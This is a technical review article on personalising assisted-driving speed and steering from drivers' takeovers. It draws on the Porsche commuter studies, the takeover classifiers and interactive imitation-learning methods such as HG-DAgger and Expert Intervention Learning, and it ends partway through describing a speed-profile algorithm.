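# Learning a driver's preferred driving style from takeovers

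## Takeovers, driving style and the learning controller

Many cars on sale can hold a speed, keep a distance from the car ahead and steer along a lane. A takeover occurs when the driver overrides the car with a pedal, the steering wheel or a lever, which is possible at any moment. Learning a driving style from takeovers means using them as training data. If a driver presses the accelerator every time the car slows for a certain bend, the car was probably slower there than the driver wanted, and its software can plan a higher speed for the next trip. The subject draws on control engineering, robot learning and the psychology of driving.

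The factory controller, the driving system as delivered, drives the same way for everyone, although people prefer different styles. Taking over takes only a moment of the driver's time and happens in the situation where something was wrong, and the car records it. However, it is hard to work out what the driver meant by a takeover.

### Levels of automation and kinds of takeover

Engineers classify driving automation using the six levels in SAE International's technical standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021): no driving automation (Level 0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full automation (5). The system controls either speed or steering at Level 1 and both at Level 2, and at both levels the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Level 3 is the first level at which the driver may look away, under set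 conditions. The level depends on which feature is switched on, so a car with a Level 2 motorway assistant is at Level 1 when the driver uses only adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows to keep a gap to the car ahead.

Levels 1 and 2 suit this kind of learning best. Schwager, Grimm and colleagues point out in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) that drivers at these levels have to supervise the car closely, so they also notice how its driving differs from what they would like.

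Every system has an operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for. Schwager and colleagues studied a Level 1 function in production Porsches that reads speed limits from a map and a camera, slows for bends and roundabouts, and follows the car ahead while the driver steers. Red lights and give-way junctions are outside its domain. Simple systems often fail to detect that they have left their domain, so the driver has to notice a crossing lorry and brake.

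In some takeovers, the car detects that it is about to leave its operating domain and signals the driver to take control. Most research on takeovers concerns these requests, especially how well distracted drivers respond to them. In a driver-initiated takeover, the driver takes control without being asked. At low levels of automation, this is much more common than a requested takeover. The driver's reason may be a red light or a faulty sensor reading. A takeover is voluntary if the system can handle the situation but the driver wants something different. Voluntary takeovers are the kind that provide information about the driver's preferences.

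### Driving style in numbers

Driving style is the set of measurable driving habits: how fast someone drives, how closely they follow, how hard they accelerate, and when they start to brake or change lanes. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that most described style by acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. For steering, researchers add the distance from the centre line and the number and duration of lane changes.

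Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, combined such measurements into a single score. They measured each driver's top speed, median time gap (distance to the car ahead divided by one's own speed), share of time with a gap under one second, and share of time above the speed limit. They scaled each measure against two hypothetical drivers, one very defensive and one very aggressive, and averaged the four results. The defensive driver reaches 115 km/h where there is no limit, keeps a median gap of 2.5 seconds, spends 5% of the time with a gap under one second and never speeds. The aggressive driver reaches 180 km/h, keeps a median gap of one second, spends 40% of the time with a gap under one second and speeds 80% of the time. At 130 km/h, the two median gaps are about 90 and 36 metres.

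A single score loses a lot of information about driving style. Someone who drives fast but leaves long gaps can get the same score as a slow tailgater, and a car that had learned only the score would suit neither driver.

### How a planner produces a lane change

The part of the software that a style has to reach, in the more capable systems, is the trajectory planner. A trajectory is the sequence of positions and speeds over the next few seconds. The planner compares possible trajectories by a score, the reward function:

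R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature, a measured quantity of the trajectory such as its duration, its hardest acceleration or its smallest gap to another car. Each w is a weight that sets how much its feature counts. Many engineers instead minimise a cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed. In model predictive control, the standard method, the computer uses a model of the car to find the best-scoring trajectory over the next few seconds, carries out only the first small piece of it, then takes new sensor readings and solves the problem again.

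To illustrate the effect of a weight, suppose a car has to move 3.5 metres sideways, one lane's width, and can take three, four or five seconds. It follows the smooth S-shaped path with the least total squared jerk. The reward is minus the duration in seconds, minus the weight w times the square of the peak sideways acceleration.

| Duration | Peak sideways acceleration | Reward at w = 0.25 | Reward at w = 0.5 | Reward at w = 2 |
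|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.2 m/s² | **−4.3** | −5.5 | −13.1 |
| 4 s | 1.3 m/s² | −4.4 | **−4.8** | −7.2 |
| 5 s | 0.8 m/s² | −5.2 | −5.3 | **−6.3** |

With the weight w at 0.5, the car takes four seconds to change lanes. Without any reprogramming of the manoeuvre, halving w shortens the lane change to three seconds and quadrupling w lengthens it to five.

The same table shows why it is harder to work backwards from behaviour to weights. Suppose the factory setting is 0.5, and the driver takes over and finishes the lane change in three seconds. Any w below about 0.29 would have produced that, so one takeover gives a range of weights rather than a single value. Multiplying every weight by the same factor also leaves the behaviour unchanged, because only the ratios matter. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.

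In a full simulated city, the weights still affect driving, but less cleanly. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained a single policy, a rule that maps observations to actions, to adjust to four weights that a user can change during the drive: speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness. More weight on comfort lowered both jerk and average speed, while more weight on aggressiveness raised acceleration and jerk. Users cannot change a further part of the reward, which covers collisions, leaving the road and breaking the speed limit.

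### The learning loop

A controller that learns from takeovers repeats a cycle. The car drives with its current settings, and the driver may take over at some point. During or after the drive, software uses the log to work out which takeovers were voluntary, when the driver first became unhappy (which is earlier than the takeover, because drivers take time to react), and what the driver would have preferred. It then changes a stored speed for one bend, an estimate of how close to other traffic this driver is willing to get, or the weights in the reward function. On the next drive the car behaves a little differently, and the driver can take over again.

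That last step matters because it means a wrong guess can be corrected, but most work on personalisation leaves it out. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers usually fit a model once to a fixed set of recordings and then check how well it copies the driver, without putting the driver back in the car to ask whether they like the result.

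The loop comes from robot learning. In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published DAgger (dataset aggregation) to address a weakness of plain imitation. A policy trained on an expert's recordings makes small errors, drifts into situations the expert never got into, and does worse there. In DAgger, the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again with these answers added to the data. But people find it awkward to name correct steering angles for a car they aren't steering. Michael Kelly, Chelsea Sidrane, Katherine Driggs-Campbell and Mykel Kochenderfer presented HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) in 2019. In their version, the expert watches, takes control when the learner gets into trouble, and then hands control back. The expert's actions while in control become the new training data.

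These methods are called interactive imitation learning, and the Porsche engineers decided against using them directly. They argue that the methods work well only when an expert intervenes consistently, which ordinary drivers don't do. A driver may override the car in some bends and leave it alone in others just like them. Interventions also serve a different purpose in the two settings. The expert in HG-DAgger corrects a learner that can't yet drive, while the owner of a production car mostly overrides a system that drives acceptably, for reasons the next passenger might not share.

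### Settings, demonstrations and questions

Takeovers compete with three older sources of information about style.

The simplest way for a driver to express a preference is through a setting. In the Porsche function, a lever changes the set speed and the time gap to the car ahead. A setting has the advantage of needing no interpretation, but the driver has to keep making it, because the function drops a speed offset at the next change of limit and doesn't save it for the next trip. Newer designs offer broader controls. In Liu, Liu and colleagues' *STAGE* (2026), the user enters one number on a continuous scale of style. *Drive My Way* (2026) describes a system that takes instructions such as "conservative" or "aggressive". Evaluators watched short clips and judged whether the driving matched the instruction. This tested whether people can recognise a style, but not whether a passenger who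 asked for "conservative" would be content with what the car did at a particular junction.

The second source is manual driving. The car records how its owner drives and copies it. Most work on personalisation has used this source because data are plentiful and the driver has nothing extra to do.

A car can also learn a passenger's preferences by asking. Kalabic, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019), in *Learning autonomous vehicle passengers' preferred driving styles*, put three people in a motion simulator and, at each manoeuvre, had them press yes or no to a question such as "Did you like the braking?" A yes raised the car's limit for that kind of acceleration and a no lowered it. When an answer differed from the previous one, the algorithm took the earlier value as a bound and searched the narrower range, until it settled on limits that the passenger found comfortable.

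Learning a driving style by asking a passenger to compare drives may take many questions, because five tuning parameters at five settings each already give more than 4.8 million possible pairs. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) addresses this by first learning from 243 comparisons made by a virtual passenger, which the researchers built from recordings of other people's manual driving. The method then learns from the new passenger, who was also simulated in the experiment.

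A takeover gives feedback about a specific place and moment without a menu or questionnaire. But drivers take over only when they are bothered enough to act, and the absence of a takeover can mean that they are content or just patient. Engineers accept these limitations mostly because manual driving is not a good guide to what people want from the car.

### Whether people want a car that drives as they do

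*STAGE*, from July 2026, still assumes that people expect an automated car to match their own driving habits closely. The best-known challenge to this assumption is a simulator experiment with 15 students, reported by Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* The participants first drove a test track. On a later date, they rode through some of the same tasks in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and their own, which the researchers disguised by changing the scenery and smoothing the steering.

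On average, people preferred a more defensive style than their own, but thought the style they preferred was their own. Preferred style and supposed own style correlated at 0.86, while supposed and actual own style correlated at only 0.40. On each task, between 46% and 67% of participants failed to identify their own driving. The authors concluded that demonstrations are an unsafe guide to preference, because people can show how they drive but perhaps not how they want to be driven. The study was small and used a classroom screen, with no sensation of motion. The preference for a more defensive style was statistically significant in only two of the four tasks, and in one of the others people on average chose a less defensive style than their own.

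Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues had reported the opposite in *Should my car drive as I do?* (2016). They recorded drivers overtaking on a simulated motorway, sorted the recordings into typical styles, and brought the same people back as passengers. Most preferred their own style or a similar one, and nobody liked small safety margins combined with high acceleration. *Should my vehicle drive as I do?* (Käthner and Griesche, 2017) apparently describes the same two experiments. It reports that 43 people drove and 35 of them returned, and concludes more cautiously that many but not all liked their own style, though not in every situation, and that some ready-made styles pleased the great majority.

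Later work tends to support Basu and colleagues but doesn't settle the matter. Haselberger and colleagues used a high-fidelity simulator with a motion system and a rural road with oncoming trucks. They automated the speed throughout, so that only the steering differed, and secretly recorded each person's own steering to replay it. Their 32 participants rated their satisfaction with a passive style at 8.3 out of 10, plain lane-centring at 7.9, the replay of their own steering at 7.0 and a sporty style at 5.7. The styles ranked in the same order for relaxation in rain and in dry weather, with and without traffic. This is probably the strongest single result against copying a driver's own style, at least for steering.

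In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) had 14 people drive manually and then adjust the automated driving on a screen. The automated driving they ended up with was slower and smoother than their own, better centred in the lane and further from the car ahead. I would not treat all four differences as preferences, because the screen offered no control for lane position and some of the difference may come from the automated system. The larger following distances are better evidence of what participants preferred, because they could set those.

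The main opposing result comes from a study on a real motorway. Vasile and colleagues had 42 Mercedes-Benz employees drive half of a route near Stuttgart in their usual style and the other half as they would want an automated car to drive. The two halves did not differ significantly. The same people then rode the route as passengers in a defensively driven car. Those whose own style resembled the car's found it more comfortable than those who drove more boldly (2.26 against 1.83, on a scale from −3 to 3). But the first group were the more defensive drivers, and nobody rode in a car that drove more boldly than they did. The difference may therefore mean that bolder drivers want a bolder car, or just that they are harder to please. And if Basu and colleagues are right that people can't demonstrate the style they want, we would expect the two halves to match even if they wanted a style different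 from their own.

The two camps disagree mainly about fast drivers, because for a cautious driver, a car that drives "like me" and a "defensive" car are nearly the same. Trust may also matter. In a survey behind FAU's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, people who trusted the technology wanted a car that matched their own driving. Nearly all participants in these studies sat in simulators or passenger seats, and none of the experiments measured what owners of assisted cars tolerate on their commute.

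How people drive manually is an unreliable guide to how they want the car to drive, and the size of the error varies with the person and the situation. This is the main argument for learning while the system is active, since a takeover is a reaction to the car's driving, regardless of how the driver drives manually. But the argument covers only the decision to take over. Once the driver presses the pedal, the speed that follows is manual driving again, and the driver may not want the car to copy it.

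## Why drivers take over, and which takeovers express a preference

The most reliable way to learn why a driver pressed a pedal is to ask immediately, because the recorded data does not include the reason. Schwager and colleagues did this with commuters in two Porsches with the Level 1 speed function.

### Seventeen commuters and their reasons

Each participant commuted in one of the cars for a week in south-western Germany. The researchers asked them to use the function as much as possible, take over whenever they felt the need, and then hand control back. Participants then used a smartphone in the car to record what they had done, in what situation, why, and what they would have liked the car to do instead. The researchers chose people who already knew both the function and their route, because newcomers had driven too cautiously in pre-tests.

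Twenty-six people took part, and the recordings of 17 were good enough to use. Over 165 drives, 92.8 hours and 4,334 km, these 17 made 3,335 interventions, one every 1.7 minutes. The count includes changes to the set speed as well as takeovers. Some drivers had long commutes or intervened often, so the researchers calculated the share of each driver's interventions made for each reason, then averaged those shares across the 17 drivers.

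| Reason for the intervention | Balanced share |
|---|---|
| Preferred speed on a straight road | 25.6% |
| Preferred speed at a bend, turn or roundabout | 14.4% |
| Preferred timing of speed changes at a new limit | 10.3% |
| Preferred strength of acceleration | 2.3% |
| Preferred behaviour behind another car | 1.1% |
| **All personal preferences** | **53.7%** |
| Traffic that the function cannot handle | 27.7% |
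| Wrong data about the car ahead | 7.0% |
| Wrong speed limit or map data | 5.3% |
| Unintentional | 2.3% |
| Unknown or other | 3.7% |

More than half of the interventions were therefore voluntary. In almost half of the traffic interventions, the driver braked at a give-way junction, and in a quarter the driver braked at a red light. Where the data about the car ahead was wrong, the function had, for instance, overlooked a vehicle or slowed down for one parked at the roadside.

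On straight roads, the drivers mostly wanted to go faster than the speed limit. In 64% of these interventions they used the lever to raise the set speed slightly above the limit, and in another 21% they exceeded it with the accelerator. Together, these cases make up about 22% of all interventions and two-fifths of those that drivers attributed to preference, so whether a car should learn to speed is an important question.

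At roundabouts, drivers wanted to go faster nine times as often as they wanted to go slower, while at turns the two were about equally common. Where the speed limit changes, the function accelerates only after the sign and slows down early enough to reach a lower limit on time. About 69% of the corrections there were earlier accelerations, and the rest were later decelerations. Few corrections concerned following distance, the subject of most research on personalised speed control. But drivers could also adjust their following distance with the lever, and the study did not count those adjustments. They also spent less than a third of the time behind a slower car.

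The drivers differed a good deal. Two of the 17 never raised the set speed above the limit, and only three ever lowered it below the limit. Six drivers made more than 80% of the late decelerations. Part of this variation comes from their routes, since a driver whose commute has no sharp bends can't intervene in one.

A preference may also depend on the surrounding traffic. Many drivers complained that the function slowed down so early for a lower speed limit that they felt like an obstacle. A driver who presses the accelerator at that point may mainly want to stop holding up the car behind, and may not mind early braking on an empty road.

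### Interventions and satisfaction

After their week, all 17 drivers agreed they would be happier with fewer interventions. Thirteen said they were satisfied with the function apart from the situations in which they had intervened. These answers support the idea that drivers usually correct what bothers them, but not always. One driver with an especially long commute grew tired of correcting the car and eventually put up with its behavior. Another sometimes felt that intervening was futile because the car would do the same thing next time.

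Schwager and colleagues also compared the drivers with one another using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Drivers who intervened more times per minute tended to report lower general satisfaction (−0.602, p = 0.011). For interventions outside the operational design domain, the correlation with satisfaction was not significant (−0.315, p = 0.219). The researchers suggest that drivers are more lenient about situations the system was never built for.

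The same engineer's doctoral dissertation, *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback* (Schwager, 2026), counts the interventions in the recordings again and finds 3,347 in 158 drives, with nearly the same shares. It reports a correlation of −0.593 for interventions made out of preference and practically zero for corrections of wrong data.

Seventeen people are too few to establish this contrast. Rough 95% confidence intervals run from −0.84 to −0.17 for all interventions and from −0.69 to 0.20 for those outside the design domain, so the two correlations could easily be equal. The participants all worked in Porsche's driver-assistance department, although not on this function, and none was over 50. The correlation also doesn't show whether intervening makes people dissatisfied or whether critical people both intervene more and give lower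 marks. The list of reasons is better supported than the link with satisfaction, because it is based on thousands of statements that drivers made within moments of intervening.

### Guessing the reason from recordings

Earlier studies of everyday driving had no such statements. Several use recordings the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has collected from ordinary drivers of cars with Level 1 and 2 systems. In 2020, Morando, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer analysed how Tesla drivers switch off Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system. Research of this kind mostly compared where drivers looked and how they held the wheel before and after a takeover, which concerns attention and safety rather than what the driver wanted.

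A 2021 study by Gershon and colleagues followed 14 drivers of Cadillacs equipped with Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 system for motorways. According to Schwager's account, drivers initiated 84% of the 2,610 transfers of control and the system initiated the other 16%. Two trained annotators sorted 399 complete switch-offs by the level of the driving task, assigning 56.4% to immediate control of the car, 31.6% to longer-term planning and 11.8% to manoeuvres. Gershon and colleagues named differing preferences as one likely cause of takeovers, but their categories do not separate preferences from other causes. Braking because a lorry cuts in and braking because the car follows too closely for the driver's taste would both be classed as immediate control.

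In *Takeover Context Matters*, Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to form the categories from 214 takeovers by eight Super Cruise drivers and 525 by eight Autopilot drivers, all of them men. They described each takeover by the car's motion in the following ten seconds, including the change in speed, the hardest acceleration and braking, and the largest steering angle. The algorithm started with each takeover in its own group and repeatedly merged the most similar groups. The researchers settled on four groups for Super Cruise and five for Autopilot.

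In the largest groups, which account for 467 takeovers or 63% of the total, the cars carried on at around 100 km/h with only small changes in speed and steering. Another 171 takeovers led to strong braking, and many of these drivers were probably leaving the motorway. When a Super Cruise driver passed an exit within a minute of taking over, the exit came 14.5 seconds after a braking takeover on average, compared with 30.1 seconds after an uneventful one. The uneventful takeovers remain unexplained, and any of those drivers may have disliked something about the way the car drove.

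Drivers using the two systems in Yang and colleagues' data took over about once per hour of driving, compared with one intervention every 1.7 minutes at Porsche. Most of this gap probably comes from differences in what was counted and on which roads. Yang and colleagues included only switch-offs with at least ten seconds of assistance before them and ten seconds of manual driving after, and nearly all of these happened on major roads. At Porsche, a tap on the accelerator in a village roundabout counted as an intervention.

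Larger datasets have not solved the problem of separating preference from alarm. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeover clips from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. They used simple rules to flag turns, lane changes and stops at lights, and reviewers then checked the video and signals. They kept the 6,206 takeovers (38%) in which the driver continued along the lane or behind another car. This sorting removes many takeovers that the system's limits made necessary, but the remaining ones still include both alarm and preference.

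Wang and Zhou's analysis offers a way to detect one kind of dissatisfaction without asking drivers. They fitted a model to how drivers brake behind another car after a takeover, then applied it to the approach before the takeover. A takeover was more likely when the assisted car let the ratio of closing speed to remaining distance grow larger than the modelled driver would have. This fits the idea that drivers step in when the car brakes later than they would, but the analysis cannot distinguish a preference for earlier braking from a response to real danger.

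When a driver in the Porsche data sped up on a straight road, the people who assigned the labels usually could not tell from the signals alone whether the driver wanted to go faster than the limit or the function was using the wrong limit, so they needed the voice note.

### Sorting takeovers automatically

Owners can't be expected to dictate a reason for taking over every 1.7 minutes, so a production car has to classify takeovers by itself. Schwager, Schick and colleagues describe a classifier for this in a paper for the 2026 IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, and Schwager's dissertation gives the full account. The classifier is meant to separate relevant takeovers, which can be used to adapt the function's speed plan, from irrelevant ones. Takeovers are relevant if they express a preference about speed on a free road or correct a wrong speed limit, because the car could handle both by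 storing a speed for that stretch of road. Takeovers that respond to traffic or to the car ahead are irrelevant.

The classifier sorts only takeovers made with the pedals or the lever's off switch. Changes of the set speed need no sorting, since the commuters never made them outside the design domain. For each takeover, the classifier receives 20 signals covering about 20 seconds, including the speed, the road's curvature, the distance to the nearest roundabout or turn, and whether the car was following another. The best of three methods, ROCKET, runs several thousand random filters over these signals. It keeps the highest value and the proportion of values above zero from each filter's output, and a linear model learns to sort the takeovers by these numbers.

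Schwager trained ROCKET on four-fifths of 3,195 labelled takeovers and tested it on the rest, in rotation. ROCKET reached an F1 score of 92.1% for separating relevant takeovers from irrelevant ones, and 77.7% for identifying the exact reason out of 29. The F1 score is high only if the classifier finds most members of a class and seldom puts others into it. For comparison, a rule that treats every press of the accelerator as relevant and every press of the brake as irrelevant scores 75.1%.

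These figures may overstate how well the classifier performs. The dissertation describes test groups with equal proportions of each reason, but doesn't mention separating the data by driver or place. Several pedal presses in one roundabout also counted as separate takeovers, so one press could be in the training data and the next in the test data. Schwager acknowledges that the method still needs testing on people other than these 17.

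The classifier's errors are also uneven. The error rates for the individual reasons imply that it dismissed about 2% of the takeovers in which drivers wanted to go faster or slow down later, but almost 40% of those in which they wanted to go slower. At turns, it misclassified a third of the takeovers by drivers who wanted a lower speed as giving way to traffic. None of its signals covers crossing traffic, so it can't distinguish a cautious driver who brakes before an empty junction from one who waits for a cyclist. A car that learned only from the takeovers the classifier kept would therefore miss many cases in which drivers wanted to go slower. Schwager proposes adding information about surrounding traffic from the car's cameras and radar.

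### Wrong lessons in a hundred interventions

Suppose a driver makes 100 interventions in the proportions of the commuter study. About 59 are useful, because 54 express a preference and 5 correct a wrong speed limit. A car without a filter also learns from the other 41. For example, if the driver brakes for a red light on Monday, the car slows down at the same light on Tuesday, when it is green.

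The published error rates for each reason imply that Schwager's classifier accepts about 12% of the irrelevant takeovers and rejects about 5% of the relevant ones. For the 100 interventions, these rates give the following rounded numbers.

| Reason | Interventions | Learned without a filter | Learned with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 54 | 54 | 51 |
| Wrong speed limit or map data | 5 | 5 | 5 |
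| Traffic | 28 | 28 | 3 |
| Wrong data about the car ahead | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Unintentional, unknown or other | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| **Wrong lessons** | | **41** | **5** |

The classifier cuts the number of wrong lessons from 41 to 5. It also discards about 3 useful ones, though probably nearer 2, because set-speed changes, which make up about a quarter of all interventions, bypass it. The simple rule that accepts accelerator takeovers and rejects brake takeovers would leave about 18 wrong lessons.

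A commuter makes 100 interventions in five drives, so five wrong lessons still means one per drive. The last row of the table is also a guess, because Schwager removed unintentional and unexplained takeovers before training, and no test has shown how the classifier treats them. If all six got past the classifier, the car would learn roughly ten wrong lessons instead of five.

### The same driver at the same place

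Another safeguard is to wait until the driver has done the same thing several times. Schwager, Svaral and colleagues proposed this in 2024 at the IEEE International Conference on Intelligent Transportation Systems, using the recordings of the 17 commuters. They divided the places where preferences had shown up into six kinds: straight roads, speed limit increases, speed limit decreases, roundabouts, bends and turns. For each kind, they calculated an intervention rate, the share of passes on which a driver changed the speed. They left out passes behind a slower car because the driver could not have sped up there.

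The rates are evidence against one new setting for everybody. Schwager reports that drivers sped up on 66% of free passes through roundabouts, but on no more than 34% at any other kind of place. A general setting for each driver does little better. Only four drivers intervened in the same direction on at least 90% of their passes at any kind of place, and all four did so at roundabouts. A driver's response can differ even between two bends on the same road. In one recording, on a winding road with a limit of 100 km/h, the function slowed to about 80 km/h for one bend and 70 km/h for the next. The driver accepted the first speed and pressed the accelerator only in the second bend.

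Individual places gave a clearer result. Schwager examined 1,185 combinations of one driver and one place, each with at least three free passes:

- In 29% of them, the driver intervened in the same direction on at least two-thirds of the passes, which counted as consistent.
- In 59%, the driver intervened on a quarter of the passes or fewer, so the factory speed could stay.
- In the remaining 12%, the behaviour was too mixed to support a decision.

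Of the 1,500 preference interventions in this sample, 84% occurred at places where the driver was consistent. Schwager interprets this as the share a car could avoid by storing a speed for each of those places.

Two interventions in three passes is a lenient threshold, and Schwager recommends a stricter one once more data are available. The 84% also follows partly from the definition, because places where someone nearly always intervenes will contain most of the interventions. The small size of the mixed group is better evidence. On straight roads, drivers sped up on 34% of free passes. If they had all done so at random at that rate, 44% of the stretches with three passes would have shown exactly one such intervention and counted as mixed. The actual share of mixed cases was 12%. The mixed group would also be small if drivers intervened nearly everywhere or nearly nowhere, but only three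 of the 17 came close to either extreme on straight roads.

A car should therefore store what it learns by place. Most work on personalisation instead adjusts a general setting, such as the sideways acceleration allowed in bends. If a driver speeds up in two particular bends, the car needs to store a speed for each, because a higher limit for all bends would also make it faster in those where the driver already likes its speed. However, stored speeds are no use on an unfamiliar road. The data could not show whether some places need the same correction for everybody, because 77% of the places had each been visited by only one driver.

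Requiring a takeover to recur at the same place filters out slips and passing moods, since few people press the wrong pedal at the same spot on three mornings. It doesn't filter out braking at a junction where the driver has to give way every morning. Only the classifier can exclude that braking, and it may repeat an error there because it receives much the same signals each time.

Schwager and colleagues used neither filter in their later simulator experiment with 43 drivers. The route contained nothing outside the design domain, so the drivers never had to intervene because of traffic. But the function also learned from unintentional interventions, and the affected drivers found it difficult and irritating to correct what it had learned.

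## Turning pedal presses into a new speed profile

After identifying the takeovers that express a preference, the car still has to work out what speed the driver wanted, and the recorded speed is a poor guide. One of the Porsche commuters came to two drops in the speed limit in quick succession and pressed the accelerator four times. After each press, the function resumed control and slowed the car, so the speed kept rising and falling. In a note recorded afterwards, the driver asked for a later and smoother deceleration. Replaying the recorded speed on the next trip would have repeated all four surges.

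Schwager and colleagues use this case in their simulator paper to introduce an algorithm that estimates the driver's preferred speed from such recordings. They assume that drivers react late and then overreact, though the evidence is much better for the delay than for the overreaction.

### Why the recording starts too late

A driver can object only to something the car has already begun to do. If the car starts to slow down 200 metres before a village, the driver has to feel the braking, decide it is too early and move a foot to the accelerator. Until the driver presses the pedal, the recording shows the factory speed and no sign of an objection.

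A late start also makes the correction stronger. To slow from 20 to 15 m/s over 100 metres, a car has to brake at about 0.9 m/s². A driver who waits until 50 metres remain has to brake twice as hard, even if they would have preferred to brake gently. Hard braking during a takeover is therefore weak evidence that the driver likes hard braking.

In Wang and Zhou's real-road recordings, when drivers took over by braking, the average time to collision (the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed) kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the system logged that it had switched off. A car that copied the first second of such a takeover would therefore reproduce a situation that was still getting worse. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the logged switch-off, but the median lead was only 0.08 seconds, so this matters little for learning.

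These drivers also generally braked harder than the gap and closing speed required. However, that comparison assumes that the car ahead holds its speed and that the driver reacts instantly, so it doesn't show that the drivers braked harder than they needed to, let alone harder than they wanted to.

### Good states and bad states

Robotics researchers had already encountered the problem of late corrections. HG-DAgger, the method in which an expert takes control when the learner gets into trouble, trains only on what the expert does while in control. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how this can fail. A learner comes to a fork where the left branch always leads to trouble. Whenever it goes left, the expert takes over and steers it out. The learner can copy those recoveries perfectly and still go left every time, because its training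 data contain nothing about the choice at the fork. Similarly, a car trained this way might learn to speed up again after slowing too early, without learning to start slowing later.

Expert Intervention Learning also uses the period before the takeover. It sorts the recording into three groups:

- **Good enough:** everything from the start until shortly before the takeover, since the expert could have stepped in and didn't.
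- **Bad:** the last stretch before the takeover and, optionally, the first moments after it.
- **To be imitated:** everything the expert did while in control.

The groups can overlap, because an expert may do the right thing in a place where the car should never have been. The learner assigns a score Q(s, a) to taking action a in situation s, and a higher score is worse. Training pushes the scores towards three conditions:

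Q(s, a) ≤ B where the driving was good enough

Q(s, a) > B where it was bad

Q(s, expert's action) < Q(s, any other action) while the expert was in control

B is a fixed threshold, and its exact value doesn't matter. These conditions don't rank one good-enough action above another, which suits a driver who accepts a range of speeds and reacts only when the speed falls outside it.

Researchers have to decide how much of the driving before a takeover counts as bad. In experiments with a one-tenth-scale car, Spencer and colleagues chose the last 15 time steps, or about three metres. If the expert took over after step 60, steps 1 to 45 counted as good enough and steps 46 to 60 as bad. They chose 15 mainly because the car planned its path 15 steps ahead, so it had usually been heading for the bad spot for that long. The expert's reaction time was much shorter and mattered less.

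In a test with a human expert on a tight right-hand corner, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions from 223 steps of expert control, while Expert Intervention Learning needed 311. But the HG-DAgger car weaved through the corner and its steering was about 60% jerkier, which is a serious fault in a car meant to learn someone's driving style. Its training data consisted largely of abrupt recoveries, so it drove as if it were always recovering.

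*Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to correct the actions recorded just before a takeover. The software keeps the last M actions in memory. When the expert takes over, it assumes the action M steps earlier was still fine and replaces the ones in between with a gradual transition to the expert's first action. Suppose the steering was at 0 four steps before the takeover and the expert steers to 0.4. With equal increments, the rewritten sequence is 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, and the car learns to start steering earlier and more gently.

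Bi and colleagues also trained their network to predict where the car should be a little later, because drivers who react quickly and drivers who react slowly usually end up in much the same place. Looking 1.25 seconds ahead worked best. In a simulated city, the car drove longest between takeovers when they combined this prediction with the rewriting.

Both methods need a guess about how late the expert was, and a bad guess can make the result much worse. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) trained a simulated walking figure with HG-DAgger on three equally large sets of corrections. Its average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones.

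They then had people supervise a simulated car on a busy motorway and asked them to become more tolerant as the car improved. Expert Intervention Learning did worst. All its test runs ended early, typically in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. When takeovers come very late, the method labels many moments as good enough even though the car is already heading for trouble. Marking a longer stretch as bad didn't help, apparently because that included a lot of harmless driving. The method also came last with the walking figure when the corrections were late. At a simulated roundabout, however, only 30% of its runs ended early, compared with 36% for HG-DAgger.

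In Zhu and colleagues' own method, the supervisor grades each takeover afterwards on a four-point scale. One end of the scale is a takeover prompted by a minor mistake, and the other is a takeover that came too late to prevent the crash. The software uses the grades to compare stretches of driving. If a tolerant supervisor took over, the driving must have been worse than anything a stricter supervisor let pass. With these grades, only 34% of the motorway runs ended early. The figure rose to 58% when the researchers replaced the grades with the tolerance they had asked the supervisors to show. Commuters are unlikely to grade their own pedal presses, so a production car has to estimate the delay by some fixed rule.

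### The algorithm step by step

Schwager and colleagues' rule applies to a curve of speed against distance along a known road. It starts from the factory profile, which is the speed the function planned at each point, and from the driver's actual speed.

For a pedal press, the algorithm first stretches the recording backwards. If the car recorded the press at the positions d₀ to dₙ, with speeds v₀ to vₙ, each position moves to

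d′ᵢ = dᵢ − α · (dₙ − dᵢ)

with a stretch factor α of 0.5. The end of the press stays where it was, and its beginning moves back by half the length of the press. The beginning can move by at most the distance the car covers in three seconds, so that a long press doesn't overwrite too much of the earlier plan. Near sharp bends the algorithm uses a smaller factor for safety.

The stretched press now begins at a point where the car was probably driving at a different speed, which would put a jump in the curve. The algorithm removes it by adding an offset that fades to zero by the end of the press:

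v′ᵢ = vᵢ + Δv · (1 − (d′ᵢ − d′₀) / (d′ₙ − d′₀))

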